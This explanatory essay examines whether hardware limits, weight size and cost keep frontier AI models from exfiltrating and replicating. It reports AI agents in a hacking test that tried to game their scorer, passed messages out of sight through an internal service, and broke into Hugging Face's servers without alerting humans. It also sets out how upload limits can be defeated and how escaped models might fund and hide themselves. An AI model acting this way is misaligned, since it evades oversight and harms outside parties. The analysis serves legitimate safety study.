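It is therefore reasonable to assume 4-bit quantization for a large closed model, but risky to assume 2-bit. At 4 bits, the hypothetical ten-trillion-parameter model would need about 18 B300 chips, down from 35 at 8 bits. That reduces the number of servers from five to three, but the model would still need data-centre hardware.

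### Distillation makes a different model

Distillation can lower the requirement much further. Developers have a large "teacher" model produce answers, often with the reasoning behind them, and train a smaller "student" model to produce similar text. The student can perform much better than it would have without the teacher's examples.

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters, alongside several smaller models distilled from it. According to CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark results, R1 scored 97.3% on a standard set of maths problems, while a student with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many, scored 94.3%. On a programming benchmark, R1 scored 65.9% and the student 62.1%. The gap in ability is probably larger than these scores suggest, because R1 was too close to full marks in maths to show much of a lead,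 and neither test involves acting over many steps.

Quantization rounds the weights of the original model, while distillation trains a student model whose weights aren't derived from its teacher's. DeepSeek's students used the architectures of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, from Alibaba and Meta, instead of R1's, and R1 influenced them only through the text it generated. A student may pick up its teacher's habits along with its skills, but distillation doesn't guarantee that it will have the same goals.

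If a student distilled from a frontier model ended up running on a stranger's computer, the frontier model would not have escaped under Leike's definition of self-exfiltration, because the student contains none of the original's weights. A defender of the hardware argument could point out that the original was still in its data centre.

This defence needs a clear idea of what "the same AI" means, and there may not be one. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) begin *How to Count AIs* with a story in which a Claude agent makes seventeen copies of itself to fix someone's home internet, with help from other companies' models. The result is a string of computer crimes. They ask how many AI actors the story contains. The Claudes could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

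Arbel and colleagues ask which AI the law should hold to account, so they look for lasting units with stable, coherent goals. They argue that a model, a running copy or a conversation isn't reliably such a unit. A cluster of copies may have the same goals, conflicting goals, or a mixture. On this view, even in the simplest case of self-exfiltration, a perfect copy with different instructions and a different history could be a different agent. By the same reasoning, a student that did inherit its teacher's goals might count as part of the same agent, although Arbel and colleagues don't discuss distillation in these terms.

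An obvious reply to the defence above is that people outside the company have no reason to care whether the AI that escaped is the original, a quantized copy or a distilled student. If an AI breaks into a hospital's network, the harm to patients depends on what it can do and whether anyone can stop it. This reply seems right as far as the harm goes, and it greatly weakens the defence, because showing that the original stayed put is not very reassuring if something nearly as capable got out.

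Identity still matters after an AI has caused harm. Arbel and colleagues distinguish between telling AI agents apart and tracing an AI's actions to a responsible human, which they call "thin" identity. A quantized copy of a company's model can be traced to that company. A student model that uses another company's architecture and was trained on text from several teacher models might not be traceable to anyone in particular. Identity also matters for deterrence, because penalizing the wrong AI gives the guilty one no reason to behave. Arbel and colleagues propose a new type of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, which would hold the money and computing power the AIs need. This would work less well if capable AIs could run on almost any hardware, because it relies on computing power being hard for them to get elsewhere.

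### How good is a model on modest hardware?

If ability is what matters, premise 2 depends on how capable a model an ordinary computer can run. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI compared frontier models with the best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming card. The best card at the time, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500 and had 32 GB of memory. Epoch AI calculated that the card could hold a 4-bit model of up to about 40 billion parameters.

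Such models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and a little over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. The longest lag was 12.4 months, on LM Arena, where people compare models' answers and vote. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from July 2025 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024, when it was among the best models. But by August 2025, GPT-5 was at 69.

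The comparison is now old, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the group's work on the subject through late October 2026, has nothing newer on consumer hardware. If the lag has stayed the same, a model running on a gaming card in December 2026 can match frontier models from between December 2025 and June 2026. The lag may have shrunk, since small open models were improving faster than frontier models on LM Arena in 2025.

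An estimate of 6 to 12 months may also be too short, especially for agents. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the gap in real use may be wider. Its memory calculation also allowed for only 8,000 tokens of context, far less than an agent's history can reach. It estimated that 20,000 tokens would take about 15 GB of the card's memory, leaving room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters. Newer designs that compress the context would reduce the memory it needs.

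The lag is shorter for open-weight models of any size. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on a version of the Artificial Analysis index made for comparisons over time, and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka also notes that the closed labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

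Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. On its own index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, using METR's data on how long a task agents can complete. For cyber skills, which are the most relevant to escape, Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 7 months in October, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. *How far behind are open models?* points out that chance can exaggerate such figures, because the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, and closed models get more lucky runs if testers run more closed models.

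None of these leading open models fits on a gaming card. If Kimi K3.1 Pro's files are as large as Kimi K3's, the weights alone would fill 49 RTX 5090s. GLM-5.3 would need at least 15, even at 4 bits. So the three-month lag applies to somebody with a data-centre server, or at least several expensive workstations, and the lag is longer for people with one gaming card.

Premise 2 therefore holds up fairly well for a particular frontier model, because nobody has shown how to fit one on a home computer without losing its frontier-level abilities. The premise is much weaker for a particular level of ability. If the lag in Epoch AI's comparison persists, a single gaming card will be able to run a model as capable as a December 2026 frontier model by about the end of 2027. Frontier models will have improved by then, and defenders will have better models too, but hardware requirements will no longer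 stop a model with those 2026 abilities from escaping.

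## Does the size of the weight files keep them in the data centre?

To exfiltrate itself, a model must first get its weights out of the data centre, which is a separate barrier from the cost of running the model. A frontier model's weights are very large files that take time to send over a network, so the developer might notice the transfer and cut the connection before it finishes.

Size alone doesn't make the files hard to move. Hyperstack downloaded all 1,561 GB of Kimi K3 before running it, as anyone with enough disk space can. How long a transfer takes depends on how fast data can leave:

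> transfer time = file size ÷ rate of outgoing data

The table applies this to Kimi K3 and to the hypothetical closed model with ten trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each.

| Rate of outgoing data | Kimi K3 (1,561 GB) | Ten-trillion-parameter model (10 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 GB per second (a 10-gigabit connection) | 21 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 12.5 MB per second (a 100-megabit connection) | 35 hours | 9 days |
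| 1 MB per second | 18 days | 116 days |
| 0.1 MB per second | 6 months | 3 years |

On a fast connection with no limit, the transfer could finish before anyone investigated. At the lowest rate, the developer would have months to notice. File size therefore protects the weights only if someone restricts how much data can leave the data centre.

### The case for an upload limit

In Redwood Research's 2024 essay *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that limiting outgoing traffic can protect model weights because they are so large, unlike most secrets, such as passwords or customer lists, which fit in one message. If a developer capped the total amount of data its inference servers could ever send out at less than the size of the weights, even an attacker with complete control of the servers could not get a full copy out over the network. Counting outgoing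 data is also much simpler than keeping intruders out of complicated software. Greenblatt suggests using several independent devices attached to the cables to do the counting, each simple enough to build from scratch.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, also assume in their report on securing model weights (RAND, 2024) that the size of frontier models makes theft "easier to monitor or prevent". A model's architecture, the design that the weights fit into, is so much smaller that an engineer can memorise it and leave with it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, that some techniques for improving AI systems can leak through a brief conversation or a few lines of code.

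A cap on outgoing data is difficult for a commercial service because it has to send answers to its customers. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second for each user. A token of English is about 4 bytes of plain text, so each user receives about 200 bytes per second. At that rate it would take almost 250 years to send one user as much data as Kimi K3's files contain. But a service with 100,000 users at a time would send that much in less than a day, so a cap that allowed for this traffic would be nearly useless.

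Greenblatt proposes compressing the text. The developer puts a weaker model, whose loss it could accept, on both sides of the capped connection. This model predicts what the strong model will write, and the servers send only the information needed to correct its predictions. Tokens that the weaker model predicts well take almost no data to send. Greenblatt hopes for an average of 0.1 bits per token, compared with about 32 bits as plain text. Users' prompts don't have to be sent back out, and any reasoning that users don't see can stay on the servers.

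He illustrates the argument with a rough calculation for GPT-6, which was then a model of the distant future:

1. Suppose GPT-4's weights take up 1 TB. If each generation has ten times as many parameters as the one before, GPT-6's weights take up 100 TB.
2. Suppose GPT-6 writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people. That comes to 800 trillion tokens.
3. At 0.1 bits per token, the books take up 80 trillion bits, or about 10 TB.

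All those books would need only a tenth as much data as the weights. If the developer set the cap at 10 TB, an attacker who somehow used the whole allowance would have only a tenth of the file. Greenblatt also estimated that GPT-6 would generate roughly 200 trillion tokens over six months, a quarter of the number in the books. He extrapolated this from a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day.

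We can expect the two quantities to be comparable for a more general reason. A well-known rule for spending a training budget efficiently is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. If the model later wrote that many tokens for its users, at 0.1 bits each, the servers would send out 2 bits per parameter. Even a file quantized to 4 bits per parameter is twice that size. Greenblatt thinks a company's best model probably won't process more than 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, because at that point the company would do better to spend the money on training a better model. Most of those tokens would be text that the model reads, which doesn't count towards the cap.

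Greenblatt is not a security expert, and he acknowledged his uncertainty. He estimated a 25% chance that developers could use such a cap fairly cheaply to rule out any theft that didn't involve getting past the data centre's physical security. He thought there was about a 60% chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful defence even without that guarantee.

### Where the arithmetic weakens

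The figure of 0.1 bits per token is optimistic. Greenblatt's colleague Fabien Roger tested the idea on small, old models and got below 1 bit per token, but Greenblatt thought that reaching 0.1 would probably require further measures, such as training the strong model to be more predictable. At 1 bit per token, the 8 billion books would take up 100 TB, as much as the weights.

The 100 TB file also looks too large, since Kimi K3 takes up only about one sixty-fourth as much space. Even at 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up more than six times as much space as Kimi K3's weights, and about as much as the weights of the ten-trillion-parameter model.

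Smaller models are harder still to protect this way. At a limit of 1 MB per second, uploading the 54 GB of a 27-billion-parameter model would take 15 hours, and quantization would shorten the transfer further. Greenblatt concedes that the scheme suits a developer's best model more than its cheaper ones, which companies build to produce enormous amounts of text. The trend towards mixture-of-experts models helps the defender, because these models have such large files.

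Legitimate traffic is growing too. More people use these services, and agents write far more than chatbots do. Pictures, sound and video take much more data than text. A one-megabyte picture takes as much data as about 250,000 tokens of plain text, and Greenblatt's compression scheme was designed for text only. A developer's own researchers also move a lot of data. Greenblatt proposes putting their servers next to the inference servers, behind a separate limit, so that most of their work doesn't have to cross the outer boundary.

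A cap can still be useful when traffic exceeds the size of the weights. Most of the traffic is answers to real customers, who would notice if the answers became strange, so an attacker would struggle to use more than a small part of it. Even a cap that is ten times too loose in theory could still make a theft slow and conspicuous.

The attacker can compress data as well, though. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that weights can be compressed much further for a transfer than for normal use. They estimate that this could cut the time for a theft from months to days, although their main tests were on small models. A developer that bases its limit on the normal size of the file may therefore set it far too high.

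### Limits in practice

Anthropic has described its limits on outgoing data several times since May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls these limits "preliminary" and singles them out as experimental among more than 100 new controls. The company expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed, so they were not that low in May 2025. An early benefit was that setting limits required Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. The company also thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

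By April 2026, Anthropic listed the limits first among ten notable security controls in its risk report on the model Mythos Preview. It described the weights as "multi-terabyte" and claimed only that the limits made removing them "more time-consuming and detectable". In the same report, Anthropic rated weight security, together with other blocking measures and monitoring, as a "weak mitigating factor" against the risk that Mythos Preview might copy its own weights to an outside server. It thought that any single attempt was somewhat unlikely to succeed and that a failed one would probably be noticed. It relied more on the model's apparent lack of any wish to leave and its limited ability to do serious harm if it did leave.

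The limits were still on the list in August 2026, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's next report. Anthropic had removed caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version without saying which six. Anthropic's descriptions give no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't use the formula above to calculate how long a transfer would take.

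A limit on outgoing data also protects only the copies behind it. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' own machines and laptops, though this is becoming less common. Network controls can also fail through simple mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models had reached the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured. These incidents differ from a leak of weights, but a cap on outgoing data depends on the same kind of configuration being right everywhere.

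### Human thieves

A person could also steal the weights. RAND's 2024 report is mostly about such theft, and its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and in government. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, and describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. The report sets out five levels of security to match these attackers. The first protects against amateurs, the third against organised cybercriminals and some insiders, and the fifth against a state that has made the company a priority target. Work on the fifth level is at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the first revision of a standard for it, and is intended to provide protection that "could plausibly thwart" the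 most capable states.

Anthropic places itself well below that level. Its protections are meant to stop most criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic does not claim to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or sophisticated insiders. According to rud.is, the August report added that no frontier developer could currently withstand such attackers.

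Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as one who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic wrote the definition with employees in mind, but an AI agent doing research on those systems would seem to fit it too. The company acknowledges that Mythos Preview occasionally receives "relatively sensitive internal access". If Anthropic's security can't be relied on against a skilled employee with that access, there is little reason to rely on it against an equally skilled agent, except that Anthropic can watch the agent more closely.

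A human thief can get around both barriers that a model acting alone would face. Kimi K3's files would fit on a two-terabyte portable drive, and a limit on network traffic wouldn't stop someone from carrying the drive out. This is why Greenblatt's 25% estimate excludes physical theft, and why his design for a secure data centre has a single entrance where guards search everyone who leaves. The thief may also have access to suitable hardware, since a state or a large company could already own the servers and a criminal group could pay for them.

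RAND treats the hardware as a minor obstacle for thieves. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but someone who stole a finished model like it would need only its architecture and enough computing power for inference. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and inference would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. RAND also notes that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

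Theft puts a model on computers its developer doesn't control, which is what premise 1 requires, and the thief could give the model tools, money and internet access. But theft doesn't refute the claim that a model can't escape on its own, because a stolen model hasn't exfiltrated itself.

A limit on outgoing data is a security measure that the developer chooses, whether a person or a model is moving the files. The developer can tighten it, relax it for convenience or forget to apply it to some server, and it stops mattering once a complete copy is outside the data centre. The amount of memory needed to run the model, however, depends on the model itself, so that requirement applies wherever the files go.

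## Could an escaped model rent or steal hardware?

An escaped model would not have to buy hardware, because dozens of companies rent out GPUs by the hour. A small business could afford to rent enough of them to run one copy of most open-weight models. This counts against premise 3 of the hardware argument, which is that an escaped model could not get and keep enough suitable hardware.

### What one copy costs

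The larger Qwen model in the Palisade experiment needed two H100s, which Air and colleagues priced at $5 to $8 an hour. The smaller one needed a single A100, at $1 to $2 an hour. Running around the clock for a month (about 730 hours) would cost roughly $3,700 to $5,800 for the two H100s and $700 to $1,500 for the A100.

Stronger models need a whole server. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s rented for $2.74 per chip per hour in mid-October 2026, according to an index of actual rentals. At that price, a server with eight H100s costs about $22 an hour, or $16,000 a month. The median advertised price was higher, at $3.53 per chip per hour. The largest cloud companies charge several times more for the same hardware. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) gives Google's list price for an eight-H100 server as $88.49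 an hour, or nearly $65,000 a month.

The table shows the estimated cost of renting hardware for models of different sizes. The A100, H100 and H200 prices are October rates from the rental company Massed Compute, as listed in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026). The B300 price of $10.85 an hour is an estimate for late November from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

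| Model | Rented hardware | Rent per hour | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | $1.35 | About $990 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | $5.46 | About $4,000 |
| GLM-5.3 | Eight H200s | $28.96 | About $21,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Eight B300s | $86.80 | About $63,000 |
| Hypothetical closed model, ten trillion parameters at 8 bits | Five servers with eight B300s each | $434 | About $317,000 |

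Kimi K3 is no cheaper to run on older chips. The 32 H100s that Hyperstack used would cost about $88 an hour at the October index price, almost the same as eight B300s. The hypothetical closed model would cost about $3.8 million a year to run, too much for most individuals but a minor expense for a large company.

The cost of renting hardware is therefore a small obstacle for anyone who already has some money. An escaped model might have none, and it would also need a provider to accept it as a customer.

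### Earning the rent

Researchers were arguing about this situation before models could do much of what it requires. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (May 2024) called autonomous replication an under-discussed threat and wanted a treaty to prevent it. The essay started a long debate on AI safety researchers' forums. That November, METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Air and colleagues credit with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat.

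For escaped models to become numerous, each copy has to earn more than it spends renting GPUs. It has to get those GPUs although it can't legally sign a contract in its own name. It also has to stay online long enough to pay for more copies.

Cryptocurrency could help with the first two steps, because holding it doesn't require a bank account. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services that acquiring it is virtually the same as acquiring resources in general. The paper describes cryptocurrency as a step toward self-replication, since a model could spend it on computing power.

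Each agent would not have to earn much. If an escaped copy of GLM-5.3 rented eight H200s for $29 an hour and ran 16 agents at once, the number of simultaneous requests in Nvidia's test on two workstations, each agent would have to earn about $1.80 an hour to cover the rent. Human programmers charge many times that, but an escaped model would also have to compete with other AI models for work.

### The argument from competition

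Legitimate companies can run the same model, or a better one, and sell its work to the same customers. They also pay less for each piece of work, because a busy GPU serves many conversations at once. In SemiAnalysis's test, one B300 running GLM-5.3 handled about 34,500 tokens per second, which comes to about 9 cents per million tokens at $10.85 an hour. The escaped copy with 16 agents, each writing 38 tokens per second, would pay about $13 per million. The real gap is smaller, because SemiAnalysis's total probably includes text the model reads as well as text it writes. But an escaped model would need a lot of paid work before its cost per token came close to a large company's.

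Rental prices make the problem worse because anyone who can make money with a GPU can bid for it, which tends to push the price towards what a typical user can earn from it. A model that earns no more from a GPU than its competitors do would then roughly break even, and a small increase in rent could leave it unable to cover its rent. In September, for example, Massed Compute raised the price of an older chip, the L40S, by about 10%, from $0.88 to $0.97 an hour.

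An escaped model also has some advantages. It has no staff or shareholders to pay, and it only needs to earn enough to cover its rent, not to beat large companies. It might also turn to crime, where it wouldn't face law-abiding companies but would still compete with criminals, who can use capable AI models too.

Falling behind newer models is probably a bigger problem for it. A model that could earn good money when it escaped would face stronger competitors within months, and as Leike pointed out, it would lack the GPUs to train a successor. It could keep up by downloading and running each new open-weight model, but its own weights would then no longer be in use, and it is debatable whether the original model would still have escaped in any meaningful sense.

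The competition argument implies that a typical escaped model would struggle to grow, which supports the economic version of the hardware argument. It doesn't show that escape is impossible, and it is much weaker for a model that has savings, a human backer, or an unusually profitable crime.

### Getting an account

A model with money still has to get a provider to rent it a machine. Some providers require only a working payment method, while others require proof of identity. One participant in the forum debate said they had just rented three servers, each with eight H100s, without an identity check.

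UK AISI's RepliBench, from April 2025, was an early test of how well models handle such steps. In 15 of its 20 families of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts at a task, according to Air and colleagues. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) summarizes the results: models could already start up machines at cloud providers, but they had particular trouble with identity verification and fell short of full replication.

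Performance has since improved. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tasks include passing the customer checks needed for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, which are the barrier according to premise 3, and worse at installing themselves on the new machines and keeping access to them.

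These percentages overstate what the models could have done in the real world. The tasks are simplified, and the UK AI Security Institute thought the models of the time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without being noticed. A model with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four in about 13% of attempts. In practice it could often try again, although a failed identity check might alert the provider. The Institute had not seen any model try to replicate itself spontaneously.

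The Institute's results cover only models released by October 2025, so they are well out of date. Progress since then can be estimated from the length of tasks that models can complete. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites METR's measurement that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The paper puts the threshold for autonomous replication at tasks lasting weeks. Air and colleagues cite a later METR estimate that the task length was doubling roughly every four months. If that pace continued, it would have reached about 36 hours, almost a full working week, by December 2026 and would pass three working weeks by August 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and software tasks don't test whether a model can get past a suspicious account manager. But it suggests that a conclusion drawn from the 2025 models may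 soon stop being true, if it hasn't already.

Identity checks can also confirm that a real person is behind an account without revealing that the person is helping a model, knowingly or not. Better tests of AI models wouldn't reveal this weakness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions early evaluations in which a model got a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, by claiming to have impaired vision. A model might also use false identities or stolen accounts. Criminals already use all of these methods, so providers have some experience dealing with them.

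### What the law requires of providers

The United States has proposed general identity checks for cloud customers but appears not to have finished the rule. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), a law firm's summary. Banks call such checks "know your customer" (KYC). AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 article from an identity-checking company, still describes the final rule as forthcoming and says providers will probably have a year to comply after the rule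 is issued.

Even the full proposal would leave gaps. It covers American providers and their resellers, so a model could look for a provider elsewhere. The duty to report transactions applies to customers who might train large AI models, and an escaped model would need far less computing power just to keep running than it takes to train one. Still, requiring an identity document would remove the easiest option, which is to rent from an American company that doesn't ask for one.

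A newer rule does deal with remote access to AI chips, but its purpose is to stop foreign companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. BIS (2026) issued the rule in November. It took effect on 19 November, according to another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries.

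The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure used in export controls. That is about 750 H100s, which could run more than 20 copies of Kimi K3 on Hyperstack's setup. The rule may lead data centres to find out more about who their large customers are, but it was not designed to catch an anonymous customer who rents one server. The rule also formally cancelled most of a January 2025 rule that would have put some AI model weights under export control. The government had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the earlier rule.

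### Taking hardware without paying

A model that couldn't rent hardware might try to steal it. In the Palisade experiment, agents took over GPU servers that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable. But Air and colleagues note that only a small share of internet-connected servers have suitable GPUs, and they think that finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck for replication outside experiments.

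Hardware requirements make stealing hardware much harder for a large model than for a small one. A model that fits on one A100 has many more potential hosts than Kimi K3, which needs a top-end server or several older ones linked together. Those GPUs are also so expensive that their owner would probably notice someone else using them, because the owner couldn't use or sell that time. Renting avoids this problem because the owner is paid.

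### Detection and shutdown

Sceptics in the forum debate thought the payment step would be relatively easy to police. A government may struggle to stop an anonymous scam, but the companies that sell and rent GPUs have addresses, bank accounts and businesses to protect. The sceptics' opponents replied that GPUs are too widely available for this to work. Gaming cards and data-centre chips are spread around the world, and a crackdown by the United States and its allies would still leave countries with laxer rules. The authorities would have to persuade or compel nearly every provider, because an escaped model needs only one to accept it.

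*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, supports the second group's view. It argues that frontier models are small enough that a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster. It says that such a model could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down if it could also replicate itself. It adds that some replicating models might spread widely without being able to do much harm.

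Providers might not recognize an escaped model, and they may not want to look very hard either. A company running an open-weight model for its customers and an escaped model running itself would both keep a set of GPUs busy all day, so the provider could easily mistake one for the other. In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario written as a forecast, a provider notices several accounts that pay for large machines in cryptocurrency. Instead of reporting them and losing the income, somebody at the company copies the model and sells access to it. The story isn't evidence that this would happen, but the conflict of interest is real, because the company best placed to notice an escaped model would also be earning money from it.

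Another objection is that escaped models become easier to find as they multiply, because more copies leave more accounts, payments and victims for investigators to follow. The reply in the debate was that copies could work in small groups that know little about each other, as insurgents and criminal hackers do, and that governments have found such networks very hard to eliminate.

A simple calculation suggests that both sides have a point. If copies spend everything they earn on rent, then:

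> copies next month = copies this month × share that avoid shutdown × (income per copy ÷ rent per copy)

Suppose each copy earns 10% more than its rent every month and spends the profit on renting hardware for more copies. Without any shutdowns, ten copies become about 31 in a year. If providers shut down 10% of copies each month, the population slowly shrinks, and if they shut down 30%, fewer than one copy is left on average after a year. So where competition keeps profits low, providers can stop the growth even if they miss most copies each month. But if each copy earns twice its rent, providers have to shut down half of all copies every month to keep the number from rising.

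The formula leaves out savings, which would let a few surviving copies start again after a crackdown. Eliminating the last copies is therefore much harder than keeping the population small. Forum participants who thought escaped models would be hard to shut down completely often agreed that the authorities could limit their numbers.

Cost also limits how many escaped models could operate. In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, about 100,000 rogue AIs are operating by November 2026. Renting one A100 for each would cost about $1.2 billion a year at Massed Compute's rate, and running a separate copy of Kimi K3 for each would cost about $76 billion a year. Agents can share a server, which would greatly reduce these costs, but that many AIs would still need an enormous income and would be hard to overlook. November 2026 has now passed, and the escapes reported in the news were mostly breakouts.

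Nobody has much of a plan for a smaller population. Gruetzemacher (2026) points out that researchers have written a lot about preventing a loss of control over AI but very little about what to do afterwards. He proposes a response framework that covers containing an AI system, neutralizing the threat, and preparing infrastructure and institutions in advance.

### Why some researchers worry less about it

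AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies over time, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic's policy originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter protections. In 2024 the company reduced it to a "checkpoint" that didn't trigger them by itself, and in 2026 it dropped replication from the thresholds for those protections. OpenAI moved replication from the risks it tracks to a research category, so a model's replication skills no longer determine whether the company can release it.

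Some participants in the forum debate argued for a similar view. They thought renting and paying for a server took fairly little skill, since a reasonably competent software engineer can do it, whereas the worst outcomes they could imagine involved hacking at or above the level of human experts. A commenter on Segerie's essay added that escaped models would spend their time fighting off attempts to shut them down, while companies would be deliberately deploying millions of other models, some possibly misaligned, on very sensitive work such as improving AI itself. On this view, a model with the developer's permission to use its data centre is more worrying than one that has to raise $63,000 a month.

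One reply was that surviving outside the company is a useful test because it is a low bar. A model that can't even do that on its own is unlikely to do much direct damage there, so developers can rule out a range of dangers by showing that it lacks this ability. The test would not rule out damage the model could do inside the company.

The other reply was that the competition argument depends on legitimate models continuing to improve and leaving the escaped ones behind. If governments slowed AI development, escaped models would lose less ground, and those able to improve themselves might even catch up. The sceptics answered that governments capable of enforcing a slowdown could also cut off most of the escaped models' access to GPUs. Their opponents agreed this would reduce the danger but thought hidden AI systems could be harder to stop than companies, which have offices and employees.

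## Can a model act outside without moving its weights?

A model that leaves its developer's data centre has to rent or steal GPUs, but an agent can do a lot on other people's computers without leaving. In a breakout, the model keeps running on the developer's servers while the agent's commands reach machines outside. In remote operation, the harness also runs outside and calls the model through a service, which requires an ordinary computer and an account with that service.

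Neither route requires moving much data. An agent's history of 100,000 tokens takes about 400 KB as plain text, less than many photos. A limit on outgoing data wouldn't stop an outside harness, because it needs only the model's answers, which a commercial service has to let through.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented breakout happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended them to work separately.

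Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that an internal service for installing software also let them reach the internet, and they used the service to leave messages for each other.

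OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days. One was Ryan Greenblatt, who had proposed the upload limit for protecting weights. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

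The agents were trying to pass their test. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. They hoped to find details of that program on Hugging Face. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. Two-thirds also showed a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials. But OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had got its flag, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed.

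Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." METR found a few agents that declined to take part or limited what they did, but none that tried to alert a human.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. Within 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the company's systems to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

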